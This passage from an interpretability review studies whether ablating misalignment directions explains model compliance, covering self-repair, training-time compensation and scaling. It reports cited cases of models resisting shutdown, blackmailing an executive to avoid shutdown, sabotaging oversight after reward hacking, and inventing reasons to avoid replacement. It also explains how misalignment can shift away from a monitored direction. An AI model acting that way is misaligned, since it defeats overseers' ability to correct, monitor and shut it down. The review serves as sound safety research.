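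Their evidence does not fully support their claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair. They chose components whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. They also measured only the first word of a true-or-false answer, except in a test on GPT-2 Small, where the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. In that test, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

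They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in the cases they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results are compatible because removing an activation usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with its partner's value doesn't necessarily do so.

### Two explanations for the same residual

After an ablation, exactly the same residual push towards misaligned answers can result from another component starting to contribute to it or from a component that opposed it ceasing to do so. The next table shows two invented model organisms, where each number is a push towards misaligned answers.

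| Source of the push | Backup: before | Backup: after | Counterweight: before | Counterweight: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated direction | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Other source of misalignment | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Counterweight | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

In both organisms, ablation lowers the total push by only 0.6, from 2.0 to 1.4. In the organism with a backup, the ablated direction was the only source of misalignment until the experimenter removed it. In the organism with a counterweight, another source was there all along, but the counterweight hid its effect. Ablation therefore gives identical results even though, before ablation, a single direction carried all the misalignment only in the first organism.

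The distinction matters for the claim about mediation, which concerns how the model organism produces misaligned answers without intervention. It doesn't affect whether ablation works as a treatment, because 1.4 of the push remains either way.

### What this means for misalignment directions

None of the studies discussed so far measured self-repair for a misalignment or persona direction. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and listed as an open question whether self-repair occurs for features. Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues studied individual directions, but only ones involved in judging statements or choosing names.

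The 70% figure can't be applied to misalignment either. It describes the logit of one token in one model, while a misalignment rate depends on a judge's verdict on a whole answer. An ablation can change an early word in an answer, and the model then generates the later words from different text. Even if later layers restored 70% of a misalignment signal, the misalignment rate might recover by much more or much less than 70%.

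Projecting out the direction v at every layer removes whatever later layers write along v, so they can't compensate by restoring that component. They could still compensate through any direction perpendicular to v.

Soligo's group reached a lower misalignment rate by ablating the direction v at every layer than by ablating it only at layer 24, but this doesn't prove self-repair. Later layers may have responded to the single-layer ablation by writing more along v. Or they may already write along v in the intact model, and the single-layer ablation left that contribution in place. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing what the later layers write along v with and without the ablation at layer 24.

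Compensation would make a direction look less important than it is, so a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter. But misalignment that remains after ablation isn't by itself evidence of compensation. When Nadaf ablated a direction in an already trained model organism, only about a third of the misalignment went away. The rest could have remained because the network compensated, because other routes were already active, or because the ablation was too weak.

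### Compensation learned during training

Self-repair happens while a model with fixed weights processes text. Training can produce another kind of compensation, in which the weights change. If the training data rewards misaligned answers and the experimenter penalises one way of producing them, any weight change that produces them another way lowers the training loss.

Runjin Chen and colleagues encountered such compensation in 2025, according to Nadaf. When they penalised changes in the activation's coordinate along a direction for an unwanted trait, training moved the trait to other directions. In what is probably a related case, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from misalignment during training, which made the finished model more misaligned.

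*BLOCK-EM* gives a more detailed picture. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 SAE features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added a penalty to fine-tuning whenever a feature moved in the direction associated with misalignment. For a feature that rises in misaligned models, the penalty on each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the unmodified model. For a feature that falls, the two are swapped. The penalty is zero unless the feature passes its original value in the wrong direction, so fine-tuning can change everything else freely.

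After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty lowered misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 gave a similar reduction, from 38% to 3%, with little extra incoherence. But misalignment gradually returned with further training, even under strong penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the misaligned model and the unmodified model on the same text to find where the misalignment had returned. For each token of the answer, they replaced the misaligned model's whole activation at layer 20 with the unmodified model's. This eliminated the misalignment without making the answers less coherent or increasing refusals. The layers above therefore couldn't produce misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or below. Since the experiment replaced the whole activation, it doesn't show how many directions carried that signal.

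If a developer penalises a known misalignment direction during training, the model could stop using that direction but remain misaligned. A monitor on that direction would then fail to detect the misalignment.

Nadaf suggests that penalties fail where projection succeeds because a penalty only discourages the use of a direction, while projection makes it unavailable. But training could in principle have used the thousands of other directions still available at each layer. Since the projection also prevented the narrow bad behaviour, it may have blocked more than one route to misalignment.

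### Nadaf's weight edits

Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment subspace permanently by editing weights instead of activations. This test used the unmodified model, not a model organism. Nadaf projected the subspace out of six matrices that write into the residual stream, which removed well under 1% of their content. Nadaf then measured how hard the model had to be pushed along the leading directions before its preferences shifted noticeably towards misaligned answers.

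Nadaf measured a margin, the log-probability of a prewritten misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, averaged over 75 questions. He defined the onset as the smallest tested push that raised this margin to at least 4 above its starting value.

| Model and direction pushed | Rise in margin per unit of push | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, original direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
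| Edited model, re-extracted direction | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited model, random direction | 1.1 | Not reached |

A push of 0.15 is 15% of the typical activation length. The edit did not raise the onset, and the edited model was slightly more sensitive to the push. When Nadaf re-extracted the directions from the edited model, about 97% of what they captured lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf concluded that the edit had suppressed the disposition without removing it.

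The results have a simpler explanation than self-repair. The push adds a vector directly to the residual stream, so it bypasses the edited matrices, and the later layers that read the vector are unchanged. One would therefore expect a similar onset even if the edit had permanently stopped those six matrices from writing along the subspace. The test shows that later layers still respond to the directions, but not that anything compensated for the edit.

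The 97% figure could also arise without compensation. The model has 96 matrices of the kind that Nadaf edited, and the 90 unedited ones could continue to write along the same directions. The figure measures where the re-extracted directions point, not how strong the signal along them is. Nadaf cautions that it concerns what can be read from the activations and does not mean that the weights grew back.

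Nadaf also did not observe misaligned behaviour returning, since no judge scored any answers in this experiment. The same push of 0.15 had produced only 0.3% misaligned answers in the earlier injection experiment, so the onset marks a shift in the model's preferences well before misaligned answers become common.

Nadaf also reports that a prompt designed to invite bad behaviour raised the edited model's margin without any push. The main text says the margin crossed the onset threshold, but the appendix says it did not. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the result is weak evidence that a prompt could still trigger misalignment after the edit.

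Nadaf also edited finished organisms, subtracting the part of each organism's weight change that wrote into the subspace. This did not selectively reduce misalignment, but that part was only 0.3% of the total weight change, so the failure is no reason to suspect that the rest of the network compensated.

### How to test for compensation

An experimenter can first re-extract the misalignment direction v from the ablated organism with the same method. If v reappears after a single-layer ablation, later layers must be writing along it. Projecting v out at every layer prevents this, but a different direction w might then separate misaligned from aligned responses. The experimenter should check that w is stronger than a direction extracted from noise and that adding w produces misalignment.

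Finding w doesn't show when it became important, so the experimenter next has to ablate v alone, w alone, and both together. If w captures the other source of misalignment in the two invented organisms, the remaining push would be as follows.

| Direction ablated | Backup organism | Counterweight organism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| v | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| w | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating w alone makes no difference in the backup organism, because w contributes nothing while v is intact. In the counterweight organism, the same ablation removes 1.4 of the push. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran part of this test during training by penalising their original features together with new ones found after misalignment had returned.

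This comparison needs a continuous measure, such as Nadaf's margin, because the misalignment rate rises steeply once the push toward misalignment is strong enough. Ablating either of two independent directions might lower the rate only slightly, while ablating both might reduce it to zero. That would look like compensation even if neither direction compensated for the other.

Direct effects can show which later components respond to the ablation. The experimenter runs the ablation once normally and once with the outputs of later components held at their values from the intact organism. The difference between the two runs is the later components' response. Repeating the comparison with the normalisation factor held fixed shows how much of that response comes from normalisation. Both runs must use the same prewritten answers, because answers generated by the model would soon diverge between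 runs.

This method works best near the end of the network, but misalignment directions usually come from the middle. Later layers probably have to turn a representation of a bad character into a choice of words, so holding their outputs fixed would remove most of the direction's real effect along with any compensation. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing a later component's activation in both the intact and the ablated model, then comparing how much the final output changes in each. Unlike a direct effect, this measurement includes the component's effects through the layers after it.

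The remaining test is to move the coordinate along v in steps, from its value in the organism to its value in the unmodified model on the same text, and then on to zero. If a later component's contribution changes steadily from the first step, the component was already responding to v before the ablation. If the contribution changes only after the coordinate has fallen a long way, the component is more likely to be a backup. If it changes only when the coordinate passes the unmodified model's value and approaches zero, the apparent compensation is probably a product of the ablation itself.

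## Why undoing induced misalignment does not explain baseline compliance

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a well-behaved model until it gives misaligned answers, then restores the good behaviour by ablating one direction v. This shows only that the induced misalignment acted at least partly through v. The model's baseline compliance may not have depended on v, and may instead have come from parts of the network that neither the fine-tuning nor the ablation changed.

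### A toy model of compliance

Let z be the activation's coordinate along v, and let s be the strength of a separate source of compliance, such as the model's training to behave as an assistant. The system misbehaves whenever z is greater than s.

| Case | z | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 1 | Complies |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 1 | Misbehaves |
| Fine-tuned model, v ablated | 0 | 1 | Complies |
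| Unmodified model, s lowered | 0 | −1 | Misbehaves |
| Fine-tuned model, s raised | 3 | 4 | Complies |

Fine-tuning causes the misbehaviour by raising z, and ablating v stops it by returning z to 0. Lowering s to −1 makes the unmodified model stop complying while z stays at 0, so ablating v removes nothing and can neither cause nor fix that failure.

Raising s to 4 also restores good behaviour in the fine-tuned model, although s had nothing to do with the misalignment. An intervention that restores good behaviour may therefore act on the cause of the problem or on something else that outweighs it. Neither intervention fully explains why the unmodified model complied.

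### Two meanings of dependence

"Compliance depends on v" can mean that the model needs a signal along v to comply. Successful ablation is evidence against this, and the more completely it restores good behaviour, the stronger that evidence is. When Soligo's group removed v at every layer of its model organism, only 0.25% of answers were misaligned.

For example, suppose the toy model had z = −2 and s = −1 before fine-tuning, so that it complied only because of a strong negative signal along v. Fine-tuning raises z to 3. Ablation then sets z to 0, which is still above −1, so the model still misbehaves. Ablation could restore compliance only if fine-tuning had also raised s to at least 0.

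That exception is hard to exclude because ablating v from a LoRA organism's activations leaves its weights at W₀ + BA, not the original W₀. Nadaf estimates that only 0.3% of an organism's weight change wrote into the misalignment subspace, so ablation may leave most of the effects of fine-tuning intact. The result shows how the fine-tuned model behaves without v, but the original model might behave differently.

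The claim can also mean that the coordinate along v must stay low, as z must in the toy model. Injecting v into the unmodified model tests this reading, and the evidence for it is good. When Nadaf did this, up to 45.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, and Wang and colleagues got a similar result by steering GPT-4o.

This version of the claim implies less about ordinary behaviour than it may seem to, because a strong push can overturn behaviour that doesn't normally rely on v. Nadaf had to add vectors a fifth as long as a typical activation before even 5% of answers were misaligned. One would have to measure the coordinate in real conversations to know whether ordinary use ever brings it near that point.

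*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, described the assistant direction and made such measurements for it. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in their usual character. Emotional disclosures and pressure on the models to reflect on their own workings made them drift away from it. When the researchers limited the coordinate to its normal range, harmful and bizarre answers became less common and the models' abilities didn't suffer. The conversation itself moved the coordinate, so the result is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than an injection is. The assistant direction overlaps with Nadaf's misalignment subspace but is distinct from it, so the misalignment directions would need separate measurements.

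An injection can also work through a route that the unmodified model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how one direction can combine two unrelated ones. Suppose that p varies between the unmodified model's answers but later layers ignore it, while q never varies but later layers would respond if it did. Fine-tuning teaches an organism to write along both, so the direction extracted from the organism is

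v = (p + q)/√2

Adding 4v to the unmodified model raises its coordinates along p and q by 2.8 each. The output changes because of q, although q played no part in the unmodified model's behaviour. This problem is less likely to affect Nadaf's directions because they came from the unmodified model.

### Which experiment supports which claim

An experimenter can remove v or add it, and can do either in the unmodified model or in a misaligned one.

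| | Unmodified model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove v | If compliance breaks, it needed v. If compliance survives, v was unnecessary or something else took over. | If misalignment falls, some of it acted through v. |
| Add v | If compliance breaks, a high enough coordinate along v can overturn it. | If misalignment rises, the model still responds to v. |

Each conclusion also requires the usual random-direction and coherence controls. The table assumes that v points towards misalignment and that removing v means ablating it, not steering against it.

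Researchers studying refusal run both kinds of test on the same model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used 13 released chat models, so its conclusions are about how those models normally refuse.

Because the unmodified model has almost no misalignment to suppress, researchers usually have to add the direction to that model and remove it from a model organism, a model that has been made misaligned. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence that the direction mediates misalignment. They don't show whether the unmodified model needs the direction to comply, which could only be tested by removing the direction from that model.

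### Noising and denoising

The two sides of this asymmetry correspond to two kinds of activation patching, a method in which an experimenter saves some of a network's activations on one input and inserts them while the network processes another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the two kinds denoising and noising. Denoising inserts activations from a clean run, in which the network behaves as desired, into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activations were necessary to maintain it.

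Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". When both words are corrupted, restoring only the neuron's output repairs the answer. But corrupting the head or either word in a clean run breaks the answer, so the circuit needs them too. An experimenter who only denoised would find one of the necessary parts and could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism.

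For misalignment, the unmodified model corresponds to the clean run and the organism to the corrupted run. Ablating v in the organism resembles denoising, except that it sets the coordinate along v to zero instead of to its value in the unmodified model. Injecting v into the unmodified model resembles noising. The analogy is imperfect because Heimersheim and Nanda compare two inputs to one network, whereas these experiments compare two networks with different weights.

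If removing v stops an organism's misbehaviour, v was necessary for that misbehaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. The same experiment shows that resetting the coordinate was sufficient to restore compliance. It does not show that compliance needs v, because v was found to be necessary only for the misbehaviour.

Even a complete set of patching experiments between the organism and the unmodified model could miss s. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find the components that track which leader the sentence names, but not those that represent political leadership in general, because these do the same thing in both runs. In the toy model, s is 1 both before and after fine-tuning, so copying it from either model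 into the other changes nothing, however much compliance depends on it.

Compliance in the toy model requires both low z and high s, an arrangement Heimersheim and Nanda call an AND circuit. If fine-tuning had corrupted both, resetting z alone would not have restored compliance. A successful ablation is therefore evidence that fine-tuning left enough of the model's other sources of compliance intact, and it does not show that v was the only source.

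An OR circuit creates the reverse problem, because a backup could keep the unmodified model compliant after v is removed. To test for a backup, the experimenter would have to remove v together with other candidates.

### What the extraction method leaves out

A direction extracted by contrast with a misaligned model inherits the same blind spot. If misaligned activations in the toy model average (3, 1), with z written first, and aligned activations average (0, 1), the difference of means is

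(3, 1) − (0, 1) = (3, 0)

The subtraction cancels s completely. If fine-tuning had also weakened s to 0.5, the difference would be (3, −0.5), or about (0.99, −0.16) after scaling to length one. Ablating that direction would mostly remove z, and the experimenter might never notice that s had changed.

Nadaf narrowed the gap by extracting the direction from the unmodified model. Injecting it shows that the unmodified model already represents something that can make it misbehave. But the direction still comes from contrasting descriptions of a reckless writer and a cautious one, so anything that keeps the model compliant under both descriptions would cancel, as s does in the toy model.

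Nadaf describes the subspace as necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment, but this doesn't imply that the unmodified model needs the subspace to comply. Nadaf came close to testing this by editing the unmodified model's weights, but then only ran injections and didn't test compliance. The only check for general damage was the edited model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and Nadaf had no matched figure for the unedited model.

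### Features that fine-tuning suppresses

Fine-tuning on bad data also weakens some features, and these are candidates for s. Vetter and colleagues listed the 200 features whose activation fell most in each of their misaligned models relative to a version trained on good advice. Most were not obviously related to alignment. The rest included features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity, and this pattern appeared in all four base models.

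Vetter and colleagues then steered the misaligned models towards some of the suppressed features. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding a feature related to the assistant's role lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In the corresponding Gemma 2 model, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3%. These reductions are about as large as those from steering against the best persona features. If undoing misalignment were enough to show that a feature explains baseline compliance, we would have as much reason to credit the polite uncertainty feature as any misalignment direction.

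Two explanations are consistent with the toy model. Fine-tuning may have lowered s, in which case the steering restored some of it. Or fine-tuning may have left s intact, and the steering raised it enough to outweigh a high z. One could distinguish these by returning each feature to its level in the well-behaved model, and no further. If misalignment then fell substantially, the loss of that feature was part of the cause.

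Comparing the original model with a misaligned one can reveal a source of compliance only if fine-tuning changed that source. To find out whether the suppressed features support compliance in the original model, one would have to ablate them there.

Refusal is probably not all of s. Wang and colleagues also studied a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, but its bad answers fell in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general misalignment. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the standard version became after the same fine-tuning. So most of GPT-4o's good conduct on these questions didn't require refusal training, though Wang and colleagues don't report whether the helpful-only model accepted correction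 as readily as the standard one.

### Misalignment scores and oversight

The inference also extends a result about one behaviour to a different one. Experimenters usually measure misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions, whereas accepting oversight means following corrections, leaving monitoring in place and allowing a shutdown. An ablation could stop a model from giving misaligned answers without stopping it from resisting oversight.

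Wang and colleagues' misalignment score illustrates how little such evaluations may cover. It doesn't count a wish for more power unless the wish is malicious or illegal. Going by the percentages they give, their 44 prompts include ten on health, seven on unethical advice, seven on opinions or preferences, six on dangerous activities, five on power-seeking, four from vulnerable users, three on opinions about humans and two that are open-ended. No category covers accepting correction or shutdown, so a model that disabled its own monitoring during a coding task, while remaining polite, could get a perfect score.

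Wang and colleagues' reward-hacking models sabotaged oversight more often without becoming broadly misaligned. Willingness to accept oversight can therefore deteriorate while the usual misalignment score stays low. An ablation chosen to lower that score would not have changed it in these models, since it was already low. The experiment doesn't show which internal changes caused the sabotage.

An experimenter who wants to draw a conclusion about oversight therefore has to test the same model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after ablation, on tasks where it can resist correction or interfere with a monitor. If fine-tuning increased both sabotage and misalignment, and ablating v reduced both, v would be a plausible cause of both in the fine-tuned model. Explaining the unmodified model's compliance would still require a separate experiment.

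### A removal test in an unmodified model

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows what such an experiment could look like, though it concerns a different behaviour. Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct asked for clarification on 42 of them and mostly gave an ordinary answer to the others. No one had fine-tuned the model to do this, so it was part of the model's normal behaviour.

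Jalal-Kamali recorded Llama's activations at the end of each prompt. He used half of the requests to extract a difference-of-means direction at layer 40 between those Llama queried and those it answered. He projected this direction out at all 80 layers while Llama responded to the other half, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

| Requests for clarification | No ablation | Extracted direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
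|---|---|---|---|
| First half tested | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half tested | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing the direction reduced the number of clarifying questions by 57% in one half and 78% in the other. In the first half, 14 requests stopped prompting a question and two started. In the second half, 18 stopped and none started. The two extracted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the method found much the same direction from different requests.

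The random control ablations changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 answers in each half, but hardly changed how often Llama asked for clarification. However, like Nadaf's random subspace, they probably removed much less of the activation than ablating the extracted direction did.

Jalal-Kamali also steered along the direction at layer 40. The rate of clarification requests was 40% without steering, 0% with strong negative steering, and 86% with equally strong positive steering. Both left-hand entries in the two-by-two table therefore have evidence for this behaviour. Removing the direction shows that much of Llama's natural tendency to ask for clarification depends on it, and adding it shows that it can produce the behaviour.

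The direction may partly represent how ambiguous a request is. A classifier trained on the activations of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters predicted with 72% balanced accuracy which requests the larger model would question, even though the Llama model had written none of the answers. A classifier trained on the larger model's activations reached 87%. Some of the signal must therefore come from the requests, and ablation might work by making a request look clearer to the model.

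Asking for clarification leaves a decision with the user, but it is very different from accepting shutdown. A model that asks fewer questions may even be more obedient. The study is useful for its design, which starts from a natural behaviour, extracts the direction from the unmodified model and removes it from that same model. A test of baseline compliance with the same design would use requests to stop, corrections and opportunities to evade monitoring.

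### The missing test of shutdown and deference

No published experiment appears to have ablated a misalignment direction in an unmodified model and then measured whether the model still accepts shutdown or correction. The closest result is in *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models*, which ablated the refusal direction in Gemma-3-27B-it, a released chat model. This raised the share of answers affirming self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Suppressing the model's assistant identity had a similar effect, through what the paper describes as an orthogonal mechanism.

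These interventions resemble lowering s. They made an unmodified model express a less compliant attitude without fine-tuning it or adding a misalignment direction. They also suggest that the usual attitude has at least two separate supports, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction. However, the paper doesn't show that the coordinate along a misalignment direction stayed low, and ablating refusal could conceivably have raised it.

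A model's statements about self-preservation are also different from its actions when someone tries to shut it down, so an experiment on the statements can't replace one on the actions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that safety training teaches models to deny such motives. If so, ablating refusal might remove the denial and leave the model's actions unchanged. In the Gemma study, a vector derived from the model's responses to Zen koans reduced blackmail in a shutdown scenario by 46 percentage points, apparently through neither the refusal direction nor the representation of self-preservation.

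Other studies have steered unmodified models along directions related to oversight. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes vectors for survival instinct and for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. In one set of tests, the average probability of a corrigible answer was 0.72 without steering. The paper's method lowered it to 0.29 by steering against the corrigibility vector and raised it to 0.94 by steering along it. Steering can thus make corrigible answers unlikely, but the experiment did not remove any direction from the model, and its vector represented corrigibility rather than induced misalignment.

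*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) measured shutdown acceptance directly, though only as a choice between two written options, one accepting the shutdown and the other leaving the process running. On the held-out scenarios, the very small unmodified model accepted shutdown only 39.6% of the time. Steering towards acceptance changed two of the 84 eligible answers on those scenarios and two of 39 in a validation set. In all four cases, the model had already accepted shutdown when it saw the same options in the opposite order.

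Davaripour steered at only one position in one layer, with a vector at most a fifth as long as the activation, so the small effect is weak evidence against a strong controlling direction. The low starting rate matters more here, because it shows that experimenters can't assume an unmodified model complies. They have to measure baseline compliance before asking what it depends on.

Larger models aren't uniformly compliant either. Migliarini and colleagues asked 23 frontier models to decide whether a new system should replace an old one, casting each model as the old system in some cases and the new one in others. Most of the instruction-tuned models scored above 60% on the study's measure of self-preservation bias. They invented drawbacks to switching when cast as the old system, but dismissed those drawbacks when cast as the new one.

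Some apparent resistance comes from ambiguous instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a task in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered with its own shutdown. It found that the model's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal, and that the resistance stopped when the prompt stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority. In the toy model, the new wording would have changed s. A test of ablation should therefore use instructions with unambiguous priorities, or it may measure how the model resolves ambiguity.

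A direction that distinguishes good from bad conduct may also fail to control it. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Gemma 3 12B faced a shutdown and blackmailed an executive in about two thirds of runs on the same prompt. A direction in its activations distinguished the runs with blackmail from those without, but standard steering along that direction was of little use for controlling the blackmail. Steering along a direction between desperation and calm could make blackmail more or less frequent. A search for the source of baseline compliance should include directions like the one between desperation and calm, which a contrast between compliant and non-compliant answers might not find.

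### The best case for the inference

A weaker form of the inference, which doesn't claim that compliance needs a signal along v, is still reasonable. An organism is a small modification of the unmodified model, so most of the network that reads the coordinate is probably the same in both. Nadaf's directions came from the unmodified model, made it misbehave when injected, and accounted for part of the misalignment in a finished organism. It would be surprising if the coordinate mattered in both experiments but had no bearing on why the unmodified model behaves well.

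They could add that a developer doesn't need a complete account of compliance. Such an account might include the ability to understand English, which would be of little use for preventing misalignment. In the toy model, s is just as necessary as z, but if bad training data nearly always raises z and hardly ever lowers s, then z is the coordinate to monitor. The agreement between organisms trained on medical, financial and sports advice gives this argument some support.

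This is a good argument for monitoring v during fine-tuning on bad advice, but a weaker one about oversight in general. Model organisms trained on insecure code can have nearly perpendicular directions, and the reward-hacking models became worse at accepting oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. The argument also depends on s rarely failing, and experiments designed to raise z can't measure how often it fails.

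Defenders of the claim that v helps to explain ordinary compliance could test it on an unmodified model that, under clear instructions, accepts shutdown in some situations and resists it in others. The claim would be supported if the coordinate along v rose before the model resisted, and holding the coordinate at its usual value made the model accept shutdown. If the model resisted just as often while the coordinate stayed low, something other than v would have to explain its behavior.

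## Whether results from models under 35 billion parameters carry over to frontier systems

Researchers appear to have projected out a misalignment direction only in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, they have steered the activations or just measured behaviour.

Several studies extend the evidence to other models or test how reliable it is. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models and tried to undo or prevent the misalignment with further training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on bad and good financial advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*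 (2026) made Qwen3.5-27B misaligned by adding vectors to its activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty.

| Model | Parameters | How misalignment was induced | Projection of a misalignment direction | Steering | Activations left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | LoRA on bad advice | Soligo's group; Nadaf | Nadaf | Rao and colleagues |
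| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | Fine-tuning on bad advice | None | Vetter and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | Fine-tuning; added vectors | None | *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | LoRA on insecure code; full fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Drake and Eberstadt | Drake and Eberstadt | Tagade and colleagues |
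| Olmo-3.1-32B | 32 billion | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or insecure code | Li and colleagues | None | Li and colleagues |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | LoRA on bad advice or unpopular tastes | None | None | Tagade and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | Fine-tuning on risky financial advice | None | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* | Domingues and colleagues |
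| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | LoRA on insecure code | None | None | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | LoRA on insecure code | None | None | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Full fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice | None | Wang and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on unpopular tastes or insecure code | None | None | Tagade and colleagues |

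The projection column is empty for every model above 32 billion parameters and for both OpenAI models. Jalal-Kamali projected a direction out of Llama-3.3-70B, but that direction controlled requests for clarification, and no one had made the model misaligned. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, are also no longer at the frontier. Li and colleagues used the later GPT-5.4 only to grade other models' answers.

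The share of misalignment removed by projecting out a direction shows no obvious trend with model size. Assuming the unmodified models' misalignment rates were zero, ablation at one layer removed 76% in Qwen2.5-14B and 71% in Olmo-3.1-32B. Ablation at every layer removed 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 86% in Qwen2.5-32B, though the larger model lost some coherence. But the training data and methods also differ, and the model sizes span little more than a factor of two, while DeepSeek-V3.1 is 21 times the size of the largest.

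### How susceptibility changes with size

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same insecure code, using LoRA at several ranks. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 10.4% at rank one. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that between 14 and 32 billion parameters, LoRA training on this data begins to use a misalignment direction that the model already has.

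Only one model was trained at each rank and size, and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned may exaggerate the jump in the misalignment rate. Only answers with alignment scores below 30 count, so if the typical score fell steadily from 60 to 45 to 29 as the models grew, the rate would stay low at first and then rise sharply.

A second measurement makes the difference more convincing. It tracked how the training loss changed when the activations were pushed along the misalignment direction. A negative slope means the push helps the model predict the insecure code. The slope was −0.52 in the 32-billion-parameter model and +0.024 in the 7-billion one. The sizes of the slopes aren't comparable because the two models have different activation spaces, but only the larger model clearly gained from using the direction. The smaller model still became misaligned when trained on bad medical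 advice, so it was capable of misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein covered a much wider range of sizes. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three other open-weight models did so in one run, and the remaining seven did so in neither.

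With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67. For models trained on bad medical advice it was 0.90, and all 12 models in that experiment became more misaligned. The medical result is partly due to overlap between the training data, which consisted of dangerous health advice, and the test, which included sentences about human safety.

The correlation for insecure code depends mainly on models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's parameter count is an outside estimate. Size was also not the only relevant difference between the models, because Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each one. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the added misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the coding-task performance.

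Domingues and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between model size and the shift towards bad behaviour across eight open-weight models. The average shift was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, nearly twice the 0.306 in Llama-3.3-70B. In Gemma-4-31B it was only 0.079, although that model's deception score rose by 0.425. According to Nadaf, a 2025 study by Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1% in open-weight models and no significant trend with size.

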